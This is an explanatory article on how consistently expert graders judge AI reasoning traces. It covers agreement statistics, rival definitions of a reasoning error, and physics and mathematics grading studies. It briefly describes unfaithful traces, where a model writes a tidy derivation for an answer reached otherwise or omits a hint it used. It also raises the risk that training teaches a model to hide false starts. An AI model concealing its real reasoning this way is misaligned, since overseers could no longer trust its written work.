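# How far experts agree when they grade the reasoning of AI models

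## What experts are asked to grade, and how agreement is measured

A reasoning trace is the written working that an AI model produces before or alongside its answer. Developers train many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to work through hard questions in writing before they reply. The trace for a physics problem may run to pages of equations and corrections. Companies and universities hire specialists such as mathematicians, doctors and lawyers to grade these traces, and developers use the grades to train models and find their faults. Both uses assume that another specialist would grade the same trace similarly. To test this assumption, researchers have two or more people grade the same material independently and then compare the grades.

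Grading a model's reasoning takes far more work than checking its answer, but it can catch a right answer that rests on a faulty argument. A model asked to simplify 16/64 could strike out the two sixes and write 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid, since it would also turn 36/64 into 3/4, when the true value is 9/16. In medicine, a model could name the right disease after misreading a blood test, and a doctor who relied on its explanation to choose a treatment would repeat the mistake. Some tasks have no short answer to check. When a model is asked to prove a stated theorem, the conclusion is already known, so graders can only assess the argument.

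The same distinction applies to training methods. Outcome supervision means training or checking a model by whether its final answer is right. This is easy wherever an answer key exists, but it would reward the solution with the struck-out sixes. Process supervision means training or checking a model by the quality of its reasoning, usually step by step, so somebody has to decide which steps are sound. Commonly, human graders label a set of traces, and developers use those labels to train a process reward model, a separate model that scores the steps of far more new traces than people could read.

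Neither method shows how the model actually reached its answer, and the model's written reasoning, or trace, may not match that process. The model may in effect have settled on the answer early and then produced a tidy derivation for it, or it may have relied on a hint in the question that the trace leaves out. Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects what actually drove the answer, and a specialist usually cannot tell whether it does by reading it. The specialist can judge whether the text, taken as an argument, supports its conclusion, so agreement between graders is agreement about the written argument.

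### What the grader has in hand

Graders are given different kinds of text in different studies of AI reasoning. A raw trace is the text as the model generated it, including abandoned attempts. If the model writes a false equation and corrects it ten lines later, the grader has to decide whether the equation still counts against the trace. Studies differ on what counts as an error. Some developers release only a summary of the raw text, which gives outside graders less to assess.

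Some studies divide a solution into numbered steps and have experts grade each one. The researchers choose where each step begins and ends, and this choice alone can change the measured agreement. Dividing a solution into forty short steps instead of ten long ones will probably add many steps that nobody would dispute, which raises the share of matching grades even if the graders are no more discerning. Other studies ask for a first-error label, in which the grader names the step that contains the earliest error or states that no step does. Naming the step is called localisation, and it is harder to agree on than whether there is an error at all, because two graders may both reject a solution but point to different steps.

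A polished proof is a finished text written for a reader, with the false starts removed. The grader usually gives it a single mark and has to judge, among other things, whether a skipped step is a gap or something an informed reader can fill in. A whole response is everything the model returned to the user, including the answer, the explanation and any advice. A doctor who gives such a response four points out of five may be rewarding its reasoning, completeness or clarity, and the score does not separate them. Agreement on polished proofs and whole responses is therefore indirect evidence about agreement on traces. In some of the most careful studies, experts graded these finished texts, so the distinction matters when comparing their agreement figures with those from step-by-step grading.

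### Agreement and luck

The simplest statistic is raw agreement (A), the share of items on which two graders give the same label. It ignores how far apart two differing grades are, and it counts matches that would have happened by chance (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*).

Two graders can agree on most items by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of language models used as graders, gives the example of two graders who each use the same one of two labels 95% of the time. If they assigned their labels without looking at the items, they would still match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 of them, or 90.5%. An observed agreement of 90%, though it seems high, would therefore be slightly worse than chance.

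Chance-corrected statistics subtract the luck. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two graders:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here C is the agreement that luck would produce. If the first grader marks a share p₁ of the steps "correct" and the second a share p₂, then

C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two graders. For ordered grades, such as marks from 0 to 4, weighted kappa penalises a gap of three marks more heavily than a gap of one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends the weighted form for such scales because plain kappa treats even a small gap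 as complete disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D / E

D is the disagreement observed among the graders, and E is the disagreement expected if all their labels were shuffled at random. With two labels, disagreement is the share of pairs that do not match. With numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference between them. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, read the scale like kappa's, with 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and values below 0 for systematic disagreement. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of graders and with missing grades. Large labelling projects often need this because they may pay for a second reading of only some of their traces.

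Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa with a different chance term:

AC1 = (A − G) / (1 − G), where G = 2p(1 − p)

and p is the share of "correct" labels averaged over the two graders. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, retrace the derivation. Gwet supposed that graders know the right label for some items and guess on others. Two labels chosen by a guess match half the time. Nobody can observe how often the graders guess, so Gwet approximated it by 4p(1 − p), a quantity that equals 1 when the two labels are equally common and falls to 0 when one of them takes over completely. Half of 4p(1 − p) is G. For more than two labels, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give the general form: add up p(1 − p) over the labels and divide by the number of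 labels minus one.

Kappa and AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Two graders who mark nearly everything "correct" will agree nearly all the time even if neither reads the steps, so kappa attributes most of their agreement to chance. AC1 treats lopsided labels as a sign that the graders did little guessing, so it attributes little of their agreement to chance.

### When errors are rare

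That difference matters mainly when the labels are unbalanced, as they usually are in step-by-step grading, because a competent solution has far more sound steps than faulty ones.

Suppose two graders mark 100 steps. Both mark "correct" on 90 and both mark "error" on 2. On the remaining 8 they split, with each grader alone in flagging 4. Raw agreement is 92%. Each grader has used "correct" 94 times and "error" 6 times, so kappa's chance term is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.8872, and

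κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 ≈ 0.29

The chance term for AC1 is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, and

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.8072 / 0.8872 ≈ 0.91

The graders are the same in both calculations. Suppose instead that sound and faulty steps had been equally common, and that the graders had agreed on 46 of each and disagreed on the same number as before, 8. Raw agreement would still be 92%, the chance term would be 0.5 under both formulas, and kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84. In a third case, one grader marks every step "correct" without reading any of them, while a careful colleague flags 6.

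| Case (100 steps) | Both "correct" | Both "error" | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rare | 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Errors as common as sound steps | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One grader never flags anything | 94 | 0 | 6 | 94% | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.94 |

The top row shows what statisticians call the kappa paradox, in which agreement is high but kappa is low. Because of this paradox, many researchers prefer AC1 for lopsided data. The bottom row shows a drawback of AC1. The idle grader contributes no information, yet AC1 is higher than it was for two graders who were both trying. Kappa is exactly zero there, which correctly indicates that the pair cannot jointly recognise an error.

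For process supervision, the most telling figure in the top row is perhaps how often the graders flag the same step. When one flags a step, the other flags it too in 2 cases out of 6. This is much better than chance, since random flagging at the same rates would produce about a third of one shared flag in 100 steps, but a developer trying to locate the errors would still get a different list from each grader. The kappa of 0.29 partly reflects this disagreement, which the AC1 of 0.91 obscures. However, kappa has a wide margin of uncertainty when it is computed from only a handful of errors. Two more shared flags, with each grader still flagging 6 steps in all, would have raised it to about 0.65.

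The divergence is easy to find in published data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 paid graders, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject, judged how well documents answered search queries. The statistics behave the same way for documents as for reasoning traces. Graders answered a yes-or-no question about whether a document fully resolved the query, and they said yes only 11.8% of the time. For this question, Fleiss' kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Raw agreement, calculated back from either figure, was about 88%. Readers would think the graders were at odds if they saw only the kappa, but close to full agreement if they saw only the AC1.

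One therefore cannot rank studies by their kappas. Equally careful graders may get a kappa of 0.3 in a project where one step in twenty is faulty and 0.8 in a project where half are. Geijer and colleagues allow comparison of kappas across studies only in broad terms, and they suggest reporting at least two statistics for the same grades. Reporting the table of counts is better still, because anyone can compute the other statistics from it. A kappa, whether high or low, is hard to interpret when the study gives no label frequencies.

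### Scores on a scale

Doctors and other specialists often rate reasoning with a number, say from 1 to 5, and for numbers the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the items. In its simplest form,

ICC = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance between the items' true scores and N is the variance that comes from the graders, their individual leanings and lapses included. An ICC of 1 means that all the variation lies in the items, and an ICC of 0 means that the ratings carry no information about which item is better.

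Several versions of the ICC exist, and Geijer and colleagues warn that a reported value is impossible to understand unless the researchers state which one they used. One difference is whether the version measures consistency or absolute agreement. If a strict examiner always gives one mark less than a lenient one, the two rank every item alike and are perfectly consistent, even though they never give the same mark.

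Another choice makes a larger difference to the headline number. The single-rater ICC describes how reliable one grader's score is. The panel ICC describes the reliability of the mean score of k graders, and it is always higher when the single-rater value lies between 0 and 1, because averaging over more raters cancels part of their individual noise. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two:

ICC for a panel of k = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

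For document grades from 0 to 4, Schmidt and colleagues report an ICC of 0.572 for a single grader and 0.802 for the panel means. The second figure is close to the 0.80 that the formula gives with k = 3. The single-grader ICC measures how far two specialists agree, while the panel ICC measures how reliable the averaged scores are. A paper that reports only the panel figure can make the individual graders seem to agree more than they did.

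A problem similar to the one with rare errors arises when graders use scales. Both the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha compare the graders' differences with the spread of the scores, so when nearly all the items are about equally good, even small differences between graders look large. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with material fairly close to reasoning. Three language models extracted evidence from German fact-checking articles and wrote justifications that led from the evidence to a verdict. The models were given the verdict, so these texts argue for a set conclusion rather than show how a model reached one. Two annotators scored them from 0 to 10 for qualities such as correctness and coherence. Averaged over all six qualities, alpha was 0.157, while Gwet's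 AC2, the version of AC1 that gives credit for near misses, was 0.764. The annotators' scores were within one point of each other in 73% of cases. For the coherence of the justifications, alpha was −0.043, although 92% of the pairs were within a point.

Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low alphas to a narrow range of scores and small practical differences, rather than a serious dispute between the annotators. That seems right. The researchers also averaged each annotator's scores over the three models before computing agreement, which would tend to narrow the range further. But an alpha near zero still means that the scores could not reliably distinguish a more coherent justification from a less coherent one. Annotators may agree that all the justifications are good but disagree on which are better, and a training method that depends on ranking them would get little from their scores.

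### Words for numbers

Researchers often describe these coefficients in words. The most common scheme comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0 or less "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Honda and Ohyama note that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary but still recommended them as a useful guideline.

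A widely used guideline for the ICC labels values below 0.5 "poor", 0.5 to 0.75 "moderate", 0.75 to 0.9 "good", and above 0.9 "excellent". A coefficient of 0.45, which would be moderate for a kappa, is therefore poor for an ICC. For Krippendorff's alpha, Haldar and Hockenmaier describe 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement, a standard that much published annotation fails to meet.

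The choice of statistic can also change how agreement is described, even when the grades are the same. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran, Wedding and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders. For one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Geijer and colleagues regard the Landis and Koch bands as inappropriate for AC1. They add that no coefficient translates directly into usefulness, since agreement that suffices in one setting may be far too low in another. A kappa of 0.5 might be enough for comparing two models' averages over a thousand traces, but it would be weak support for telling a model that a particular step was wrong.

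### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, which is how consistently a procedure gives the same result for the same item. Validity is a separate property, which is whether the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

Graders of reasoning can make the same mistakes. Two mathematicians with similar training may both mark down a sound argument because its method is unfamiliar, or both miss a false lemma because the surrounding text is fluent and confident. Their kappa on such steps could be 1. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that two language models acting as judges can share a bias that no agreement statistic will reveal, because these statistics detect only errors that graders don't share.

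Disagreement is more informative about grading errors than agreement is. If every step is either sound or faulty, one grader must be wrong whenever two disagree. In the worked example, the graders disagreed on 8 of 100 steps, so at least 8 of their 200 labels were wrong, an average error rate of at least 4%. They could also have made the same mistake on any number of the 92 steps where they agreed. The disagreement rate therefore gives a minimum for the graders' average error rate, but no maximum. This assumes that each step has one correct label. Where the grading standard itself is open to dispute, two graders may disagree without either having made a mistake.

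Testing validity requires a criterion independent of the graders, which is hard to find for reasoning. In most studies, researchers build the reference standard, the set of labels they treat as correct, from the graders' own work. They take a majority vote or settle disagreements by adjudication, in which the graders discuss the case or a further grader decides it. Scoring a grader against that standard therefore partly compares the grader with their own earlier opinion. For some material, researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in sound solutions, so that they know the right label beforehand, or by translating a proof into a formal language such as Lean, in which a program verifies every inference. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make unprompted, and a formal check verifies the formal version of a proof, not the prose that the grader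 read.

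## Competing definitions of a reasoning error

Equally careful graders can label the same trace differently because they define an error differently. Everyone would count a false equation as an error if it leads straight to a wrong answer. But graders disagree about whether to count a false equation that the model later corrects, a true statement that it never proves, or a valid deduction from a number it got wrong earlier. Researchers who hire graders usually settle such cases in written instructions, but different projects' instructions contradict one another.

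### False claims and missing proofs

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had physicists check numbered solutions to very hard physics questions. The graders looked for the earliest step containing a false statement about the question, the physics or mathematics, or an earlier part of the solution. They did not count an "unsupported but plausible assertion" or a skipped derivation as an error unless the result was demonstrably false.

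Mathematicians tend to expect more. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which people with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error. It counts wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts as errors, as well as "missing crucial conditions, constraints, or necessary justifications that affect the solution's validity". An unproved lemma that Yeadon's physicists would accept could therefore count as an error here. Graders still have to decide which justifications were necessary, and Zheng and colleagues encouraged them to go beyond the list and use their own expertise. That is sensible for hard mathematics, but it means that two people can follow the instructions faithfully and disagree.

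A third standard judges each step against a fixed body of evidence. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that a model can answer only by combining facts from several supplied passages. A step was sound if the passages supported every factual claim in it and every inference followed. Graders could use general knowledge to understand the text but not to fill a gap. A true statement was therefore an error if the passages did not support it.

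### Dropped ideas and repaired errors

Long traces contain much trial and error, and graders differ on how much of it to count as error. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, a model may propose an approach, test it and drop it without penalty, but any false claim it makes along the way is an error. For example, if a model tries conservation of energy and then drops it, the step is an error only if the model applied the law wrongly. The error counts even if nothing later relies on it. In a pilot, exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement the graders discussed.

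Errors that the model later corrects raise a similar problem. In one of the physics traces, the model claimed that a matrix had rank one, calculated several steps later that the rank was d, and finished with the correct bound. Yeadon's rule places the error at the original claim, even though the model corrected it. A grader who reads the trace as a working draft might mark no error, since the model corrected its own mistake as a careful person would.

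Some false statements are deliberate. A proof by contradiction starts from a false assumption, such as that the square root of 2 is a fraction, and derives further false statements from it until it reaches a contradiction. In *ReasoningFlow*, which maps how the steps of a trace depend on one another, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that graders should treat such errors differently from ordinary ones. Most mathematicians would do so without being told, but a person or program applying a "no false statements" rule literally might not.

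### Steps built on a mistake

Suppose a model finds x = 2 when the right value is 3, then doubles it to get 4. The doubling is valid, but the result is wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) would mark both steps as incorrect. It classes a step that builds on an earlier mistake as error propagation, which is incorrect, and a step that corrects the mistake or introduces a sound new approach as error cessation, which is correct.

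Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite rule for propagation in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*. They judge each step independently, so a valid inference from a false premise is not an error, but repeating the false premise is. In their example, a model has to describe the blood flow in the leg veins on an ultrasound scan. In step 5, it wrongly calls the flow triphasic, a pattern typical of arteries. It then invents a mechanism for this pattern in step 6, and in step 7 it picks the option that matches "the triphasic pattern observed in the lower limb veins". All three steps are errors because each makes a false claim. If step 7 had said only that *if* the flow is triphasic, then the answer is C, it would presumably have passed, but it would have failed under Yang's rule.

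Whether a valid deduction from a false step counts as an error can depend on one word in the grading instructions. Under the main rule in Chu and colleagues' guidelines, an inference is acceptable if it follows from the evidence or "preceding steps". Their list of failure types, however, describes an invalid inference as one that does not follow from the evidence or "preceding sound steps". A grader following the first wording would pass the deduction, while one following the second would fail it.

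### True but useless steps

An early taxonomy treated unnecessary text as an error in its own right. Researchers at Meta read explanations that language models had written for reasoning problems and sorted the faults into nine types (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *ROSCOE*): faulty grammar, mismatches with the facts given, hallucination (irrelevant or wrong information that the problem did not supply), redundancy, repetition, missing steps, incoherence, lapses of common sense and arithmetic mistakes. A redundant statement may well be true, but it counts as a fault because it isn't needed to answer the question.

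Explanations at that time were often only a few sentences long, and a repeated sentence in so short a text is usually padding. Models that write long traces repeat themselves partly to check their work, so a rule against repetition would penalise some useful checking. Later projects have mostly separated usefulness from correctness. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked graders to judge usefulness and correctness separately in 1,236 long traces, which the researchers had screened to favour ones likely to contain errors. On average, the graders found 27% of the reasoning redundant.

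In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave graders a neutral label for steps that involve no reasoning or add no information, and the graders used it for 2,674 of 26,950 steps. Chu and colleagues had graders set aside headings, plans and restatements before judging anything. If graders can choose only "correct" or "error", they have to mark a remark such as "let me check this" as correct. These remarks make the labels more lopsided, which can lead to the kappa paradox, where raw agreement is high but kappa is low.

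### Errors that do not affect the conclusion

An error is load-bearing if the trace's conclusion depends on it. Many errors are not load-bearing. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 traces that reached the right answer despite a false step, and sorted them by the error's role. In eight, the model made the error while exploring or corrected it. In seven, the error was in a side remark the question did not require. In another seven, a calculation or algebra mistake happened not to change the answer. For instance, one model introduced the same wrong factor in two places, and the two copies multiplied to one.

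Only two of the 24 errors were load-bearing. Part of one question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but argued from a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. Load-bearing errors are rare here partly because they usually make the answer wrong, which excludes the trace from this group.

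An argument can also fail without containing a bad step. Chu and colleagues asked separately whether each step was sound and whether the trace as a whole addressed the question and established the model's answer. In one response, the model was asked which of two films had the director who was born first. It correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, but then answered *Please Give*. Of 2,598 responses, 145 had only sound steps but failed as a whole, so a grader who checked only the steps would find no error. Another 371 had at least one unsound step, but the trace did establish the model's answer if its steps were accepted as true.

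### One trace, four labels

An invented example shows how much these choices can make careful graders disagree. A model is asked for the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ and writes five steps.

1. Try multiplying it out. The result has over 1,700 digits, so drop that.
2. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 3.
3. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four powers.
4. Check step 2: 4 × 506 = 2024, so the remainder is 2, not 3.
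5. The last digit is therefore the same as that of 7² = 49, which is 9.

The answer is right. Step 1 correctly rejects a hopeless approach. Step 2 is false, but step 4 corrects it. Step 3 is true but unproved, though the proof is short: 7⁴ = 2401 ends in 1, so multiplying by it doesn't change the last digit. If four graders were asked to identify the first error, each could defend a different reply.

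| Rule the grader applies | First error |
|---|---|
| Require every step to help reach the answer | Step 1 |
| Reject any false assertion, even one that a later step corrects | Step 2 |
| Forgive corrected mistakes, but require proof of every claim the answer uses | Step 3 |
| Count only false claims and invalid inferences on which the answer depends | No error |

The first rule resembles the ROSCOE view of redundancy, and the second is Yeadon's. The third combines the ProcessBench requirement for justification with a tolerance for repairs, and the fourth counts only errors that the conclusion depends on. All four graders have understood the mathematics. If they met to adjudicate, checking the arithmetic would not resolve their disagreement, and a researcher who saw only their labels might easily attribute it to carelessness.

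### The first error or every error

Many projects have graders mark only the first error. Zheng and colleagues give the main reason. Once a model has the wrong value of x, its later steps may be valid algebra that uses that value, and it is hard to say whether those steps are correct. Stopping at the first error avoids this question. Each grader also makes only one judgement per trace, which matters when the graders have doctorates and their time is scarce. This method missed little when models rarely recovered from a mistake, because the steps after the first error were mostly wrong too.

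Models that check and correct themselves have weakened the case for ending labels at the first error. A process reward model trained on such labels gets no examples of a solution recovering from a mistake. Yang and colleagues tested three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions, all with the right final answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model had made mistakes and corrected them. The best reward model's accuracy in judging whether the solutions were correct fell from 98% on the first set to 88% on the second. The other two fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

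Part of this drop may come from a difference in definitions. Yang and colleagues count a self-corrected solution as correct, but a reward model trained to reject a solution at its first false step will also reject one that later corrects the error, and that rejection is right according to the model's training labels.

Wang and colleagues had people label every step of their solutions, and they also cite models' growing ability to correct themselves. These labels record recoveries and later errors, but graders must make many more judgements, about nine per solution. They also need a rule for steps built on a mistake, and that rule affects measured agreement. For example, one grader might find an error at step 3 of a ten-step trace while another finds none. If both apply Yang's error propagation and the model never recovers, they will disagree on all eight steps from 3 to 10, and a statistic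 that treats steps as separate items will count one dispute eight times. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, they might disagree only on step 3.

Neither rule has been tested much with human graders. A language model applied Yang's rule to the training data. For Zhao's, GPT labelled the steps first and two graduate students split the checking, so no two people labelled the same steps independently. Some developers don't define errors and instead score each step by the chance that the model will go on to reach the right answer, so an error the model later corrects may not lower the score.

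### Where one step ends

Graders can only label the steps they are given, and models divide their work unevenly. Zheng et al. found that some solutions had a line break after nearly every phrase, while others packed several inferences into a paragraph. They removed all the breaks and had a language model insert new ones so that each step would be a complete piece of reasoning. He et al. considered steps too small a unit for grading long traces, since many contribute little, and had graders assess larger sections that each covered one subtask. Their traces averaged 16 sections.

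Lee and colleagues, by contrast, sometimes split a single sentence. They divided "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into two units, a calculation and a plan. When they compared a language model's splits with a person's, nearly all the mismatches were sentences that one had split and the other had left whole.

These decisions change the labels as well as their number. In Chu's scheme, a single unwarranted claim makes the whole step unsound, so a paragraph with nine sound sentences and one false one is an unsound step. If each sentence were a separate step, the same text would have nine sound steps and one unsound one. Combining steps can also remove an error from the labels. If steps 2 to 4 of the invented trace were a single step, it would state a wrong remainder and then correct it. A grader who asked whether the step ended with the right result would pass it, but would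 fail step 2 on its own. Two projects with identical written rules can therefore label the same text differently if they divide it into different steps.

### How often errors reach the answer

The choice between a strict rule and a load-bearing one would matter less if most errors in long traces were load-bearing. To estimate how many are, Lee and colleagues used the traces on competition mathematics and graduate-level science from a set of 1,260 they had collected from five models. Language models from Google's Gemini family split each trace into units of roughly a sentence and identified which earlier units each one drew on. In a separate pass, a Gemini model judged whether each unit of reasoning was logically correct. The researchers then followed the links from every faulty unit to see whether they led to a conclusion.

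In the three models trained to produce long reasoning, 79.6% of the errors led to no conclusion, 6.0% contributed to a right answer, and 14.4% contributed to a wrong one. These figures are averages over six combinations of model and subject, weighted equally. Weighting every error equally instead gives 83%, 6% and 11%, with about 95% of the errors coming from the science questions. In the two models without such training, the share of errors that led to no conclusion was less consistent, ranging from 29% to 90%.

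The researchers also read 30 of the unused errors themselves. The model had abandoned the approach in 12, corrected the mistake in 10, and later rejected the assumption behind the error in 3. Two more were irrelevant facts. The last three had contributed to the answer, but the Gemini annotation had missed the link.

The method's obvious weakness is that it can miss links, and each missed link can make an error look harmless. On traces annotated by hand, the best Gemini model scored 0.646 for links, where 1 is a perfect match. Three misses in 30 suggest that the effect on the main result is modest, though the sample is small. The error labels are also uncertain. Of 153 flagged errors that the researchers checked, 94 were clearly errors, 29 were partly so and 30 were not errors. That check could not measure how many errors the model had overlooked.

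As a further test, GPT-5.1 re-annotated one model's mathematics traces. The share of errors that went unused hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused therefore looks fairly solid for long reasoning traces, but how the remaining errors are classified depends heavily on the annotating model.

### Strict and load-bearing rules

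The best argument for a strict rule is that graders can check it. For example, whether 2026 leaves a remainder of 3 has a definite answer, which a grader can find without understanding the rest of the trace. Yeadon and colleagues chose their rule partly for this reason, because asking which error was responsible for the final answer would add "a second and less reliable judgement". They gave graders an example in which the model misreads a height R as 2R in step 2, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2, which a grader can choose without deciding what the answer would have been if the model had read the height correctly.

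However, the label then points to a mistake that did not determine the answer. On Lee's figures, this would happen often, because most of the errors a strict grader flags in a long trace would be in work the model had discarded or corrected. A doctor reading a model's reasoning wants to know whether the recommendation is sound, and a load-bearing rule, which counts only errors the answer depends on, addresses that directly. In training, a model that loses marks for every false start may also learn to leave them out of the trace, which would make the reasoning look cleaner but reveal less.

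The main doubt about load-bearing rules is whether graders can apply them in the same way. The evidence is more encouraging than Yeadon's reasoning would suggest. Before automating the annotation, four of the *ReasoningFlow* researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, with two annotators per trace, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 on which steps were linked and how. But they had helped design the scheme and worked from identical step boundaries. They were also marking which steps drew on which, while a grader of load-bearing errors must also decide whether the conclusion would still hold without the faulty step.

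Graders could separately record where the false claim is, whether the trace repairs it, and whether the answer uses it. This would make the source of a disagreement easier to find. The graders in He's study did something similar when they marked correctness, usefulness and self-correction separately. A developer who wants a single score for each step still has to decide how much a repaired or unused error should lower that score.

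## Experiments that grade the answer and the reasoning separately

In several studies, the same people graded both the answer and the reasoning in the same model solutions, and in each study they agreed more on the answer. Comparing a study of answers with a separate study of reasoning could not confirm this, because the two would also differ in their graders, questions and rules. The size of the gap in agreement varies a great deal, depending largely on what the graders had to decide about the reasoning.

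### Finding the first error in a physics solution

Yeadon and colleagues, whose strict rule counts any false statement as an error, piloted their grading scheme. The lead author marked nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently graded 18 more solutions, which three AI models had written for six very hard physics questions. For each, they recorded whether the final answer was right, which step contained the first error, whether the reasoning was coherent, and what type of error the solution contained.

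Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on the final answer 93.0% of the time, and all six annotators agreed for 15 of the 18 solutions. Pairs agreed on whether a solution contained an error 85.9% of the time, but named the same step as the first error only 43.4% of the time.

If a neighbouring step also counts as a match, the last figure rises to 64.3%. Some of this rise reflects real agreement, since two adjacent steps are often both defensible as the place where an error begins. But counting neighbouring steps also makes chance matches more likely. In a ten-step solution, two people choosing at random would pick the same step 10% of the time and steps no more than one apart 28% of the time. If every solution had ten steps, the chance-corrected agreement would rise only from about 0.37 to 0.50. Near misses therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

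The other two questions were of little use. Annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, so the rating barely distinguished one solution from another. Two of the error types accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgements. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions from the main study.

High agreement on a field like coherence would have meant little anyway. In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), annotators judged traces in which a model reasoned about audio recordings. On the 96 pairs that two people annotated, they agreed 94% of the time about whether the reasoning was valid, but kappa was −0.03 because they called nearly all of it valid. They agreed half the time about which of two traces had better reasoning, with a kappa of −0.09.

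The pilot also led the researchers to settle their rule on exploratory reasoning, the largest source of dispute when the physics annotators discussed their differences. The 43.4% was therefore measured before the rule was final, and agreement might be higher now. The main study's 204 annotations covered 198 solutions, so at most six solutions had a second human reading, too few to show whether agreement has risen. The pilot remains the project's only real measurement of agreement between people. Its six annotators make 15 pairs per solution, but there were only 18 solutions, and a single ambiguous one could move the result by several percentage points.

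### Physicists compared with debating models

For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of 237 solutions, and AI models provided the second opinion. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every solution, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the solutions independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading the whole exchange. The study was meant to build a reference standard for testing AI monitors, but it also shows which judgements the physicists and the AI models shared.

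| What the graders decided | Pairs of annotators in the pilot | Physicists and AI models in the main study |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step contains the first error | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| The same, within one step | 64.3% | – |

The 51.4% covers only the solutions in which both sides named a step. If each side had picked a step at random, they would have matched 15.1% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is

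(0.514 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) ≈ 0.43

This may slightly overstate the agreement, because errors probably cluster in some parts of a solution, which would make lucky matches more common than under random picking.

The final labels also allow a rough correction for chance in the other two rows. About 65% of the answers were right, so the two sides would agree on about 54% of them by chance, and 95.6% becomes roughly 0.90. About 45% of the solutions contained an error, so chance agreement would be about 50%, and 79.3% becomes roughly 0.58. The order is the same after the correction, with the two sides agreeing closely on answers, moderately on whether there was an error, and less well on where it was.

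These figures compare people with models, so they do not show how often two physicists would agree. Two physicists might agree more often than a physicist and a model, because they may overlook the same things. The 51.4% may also come from only 37 solutions. Yeadon and colleagues mention 19 solutions in which both sides and the final standard chose the same step, and 19 out of 37 is 51.4%.

When graders agree on whether a solution contains an error, they are partly agreeing on whether its answer is right. They had the reference answers, so when a model's answer was wrong, they knew there was an error somewhere before they read the working. They had no such clue for the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty argument. The lead author, who settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label, decided the label for 16 of these 24 (two-thirds), compared with 26 of the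 other 213 (about 12%).

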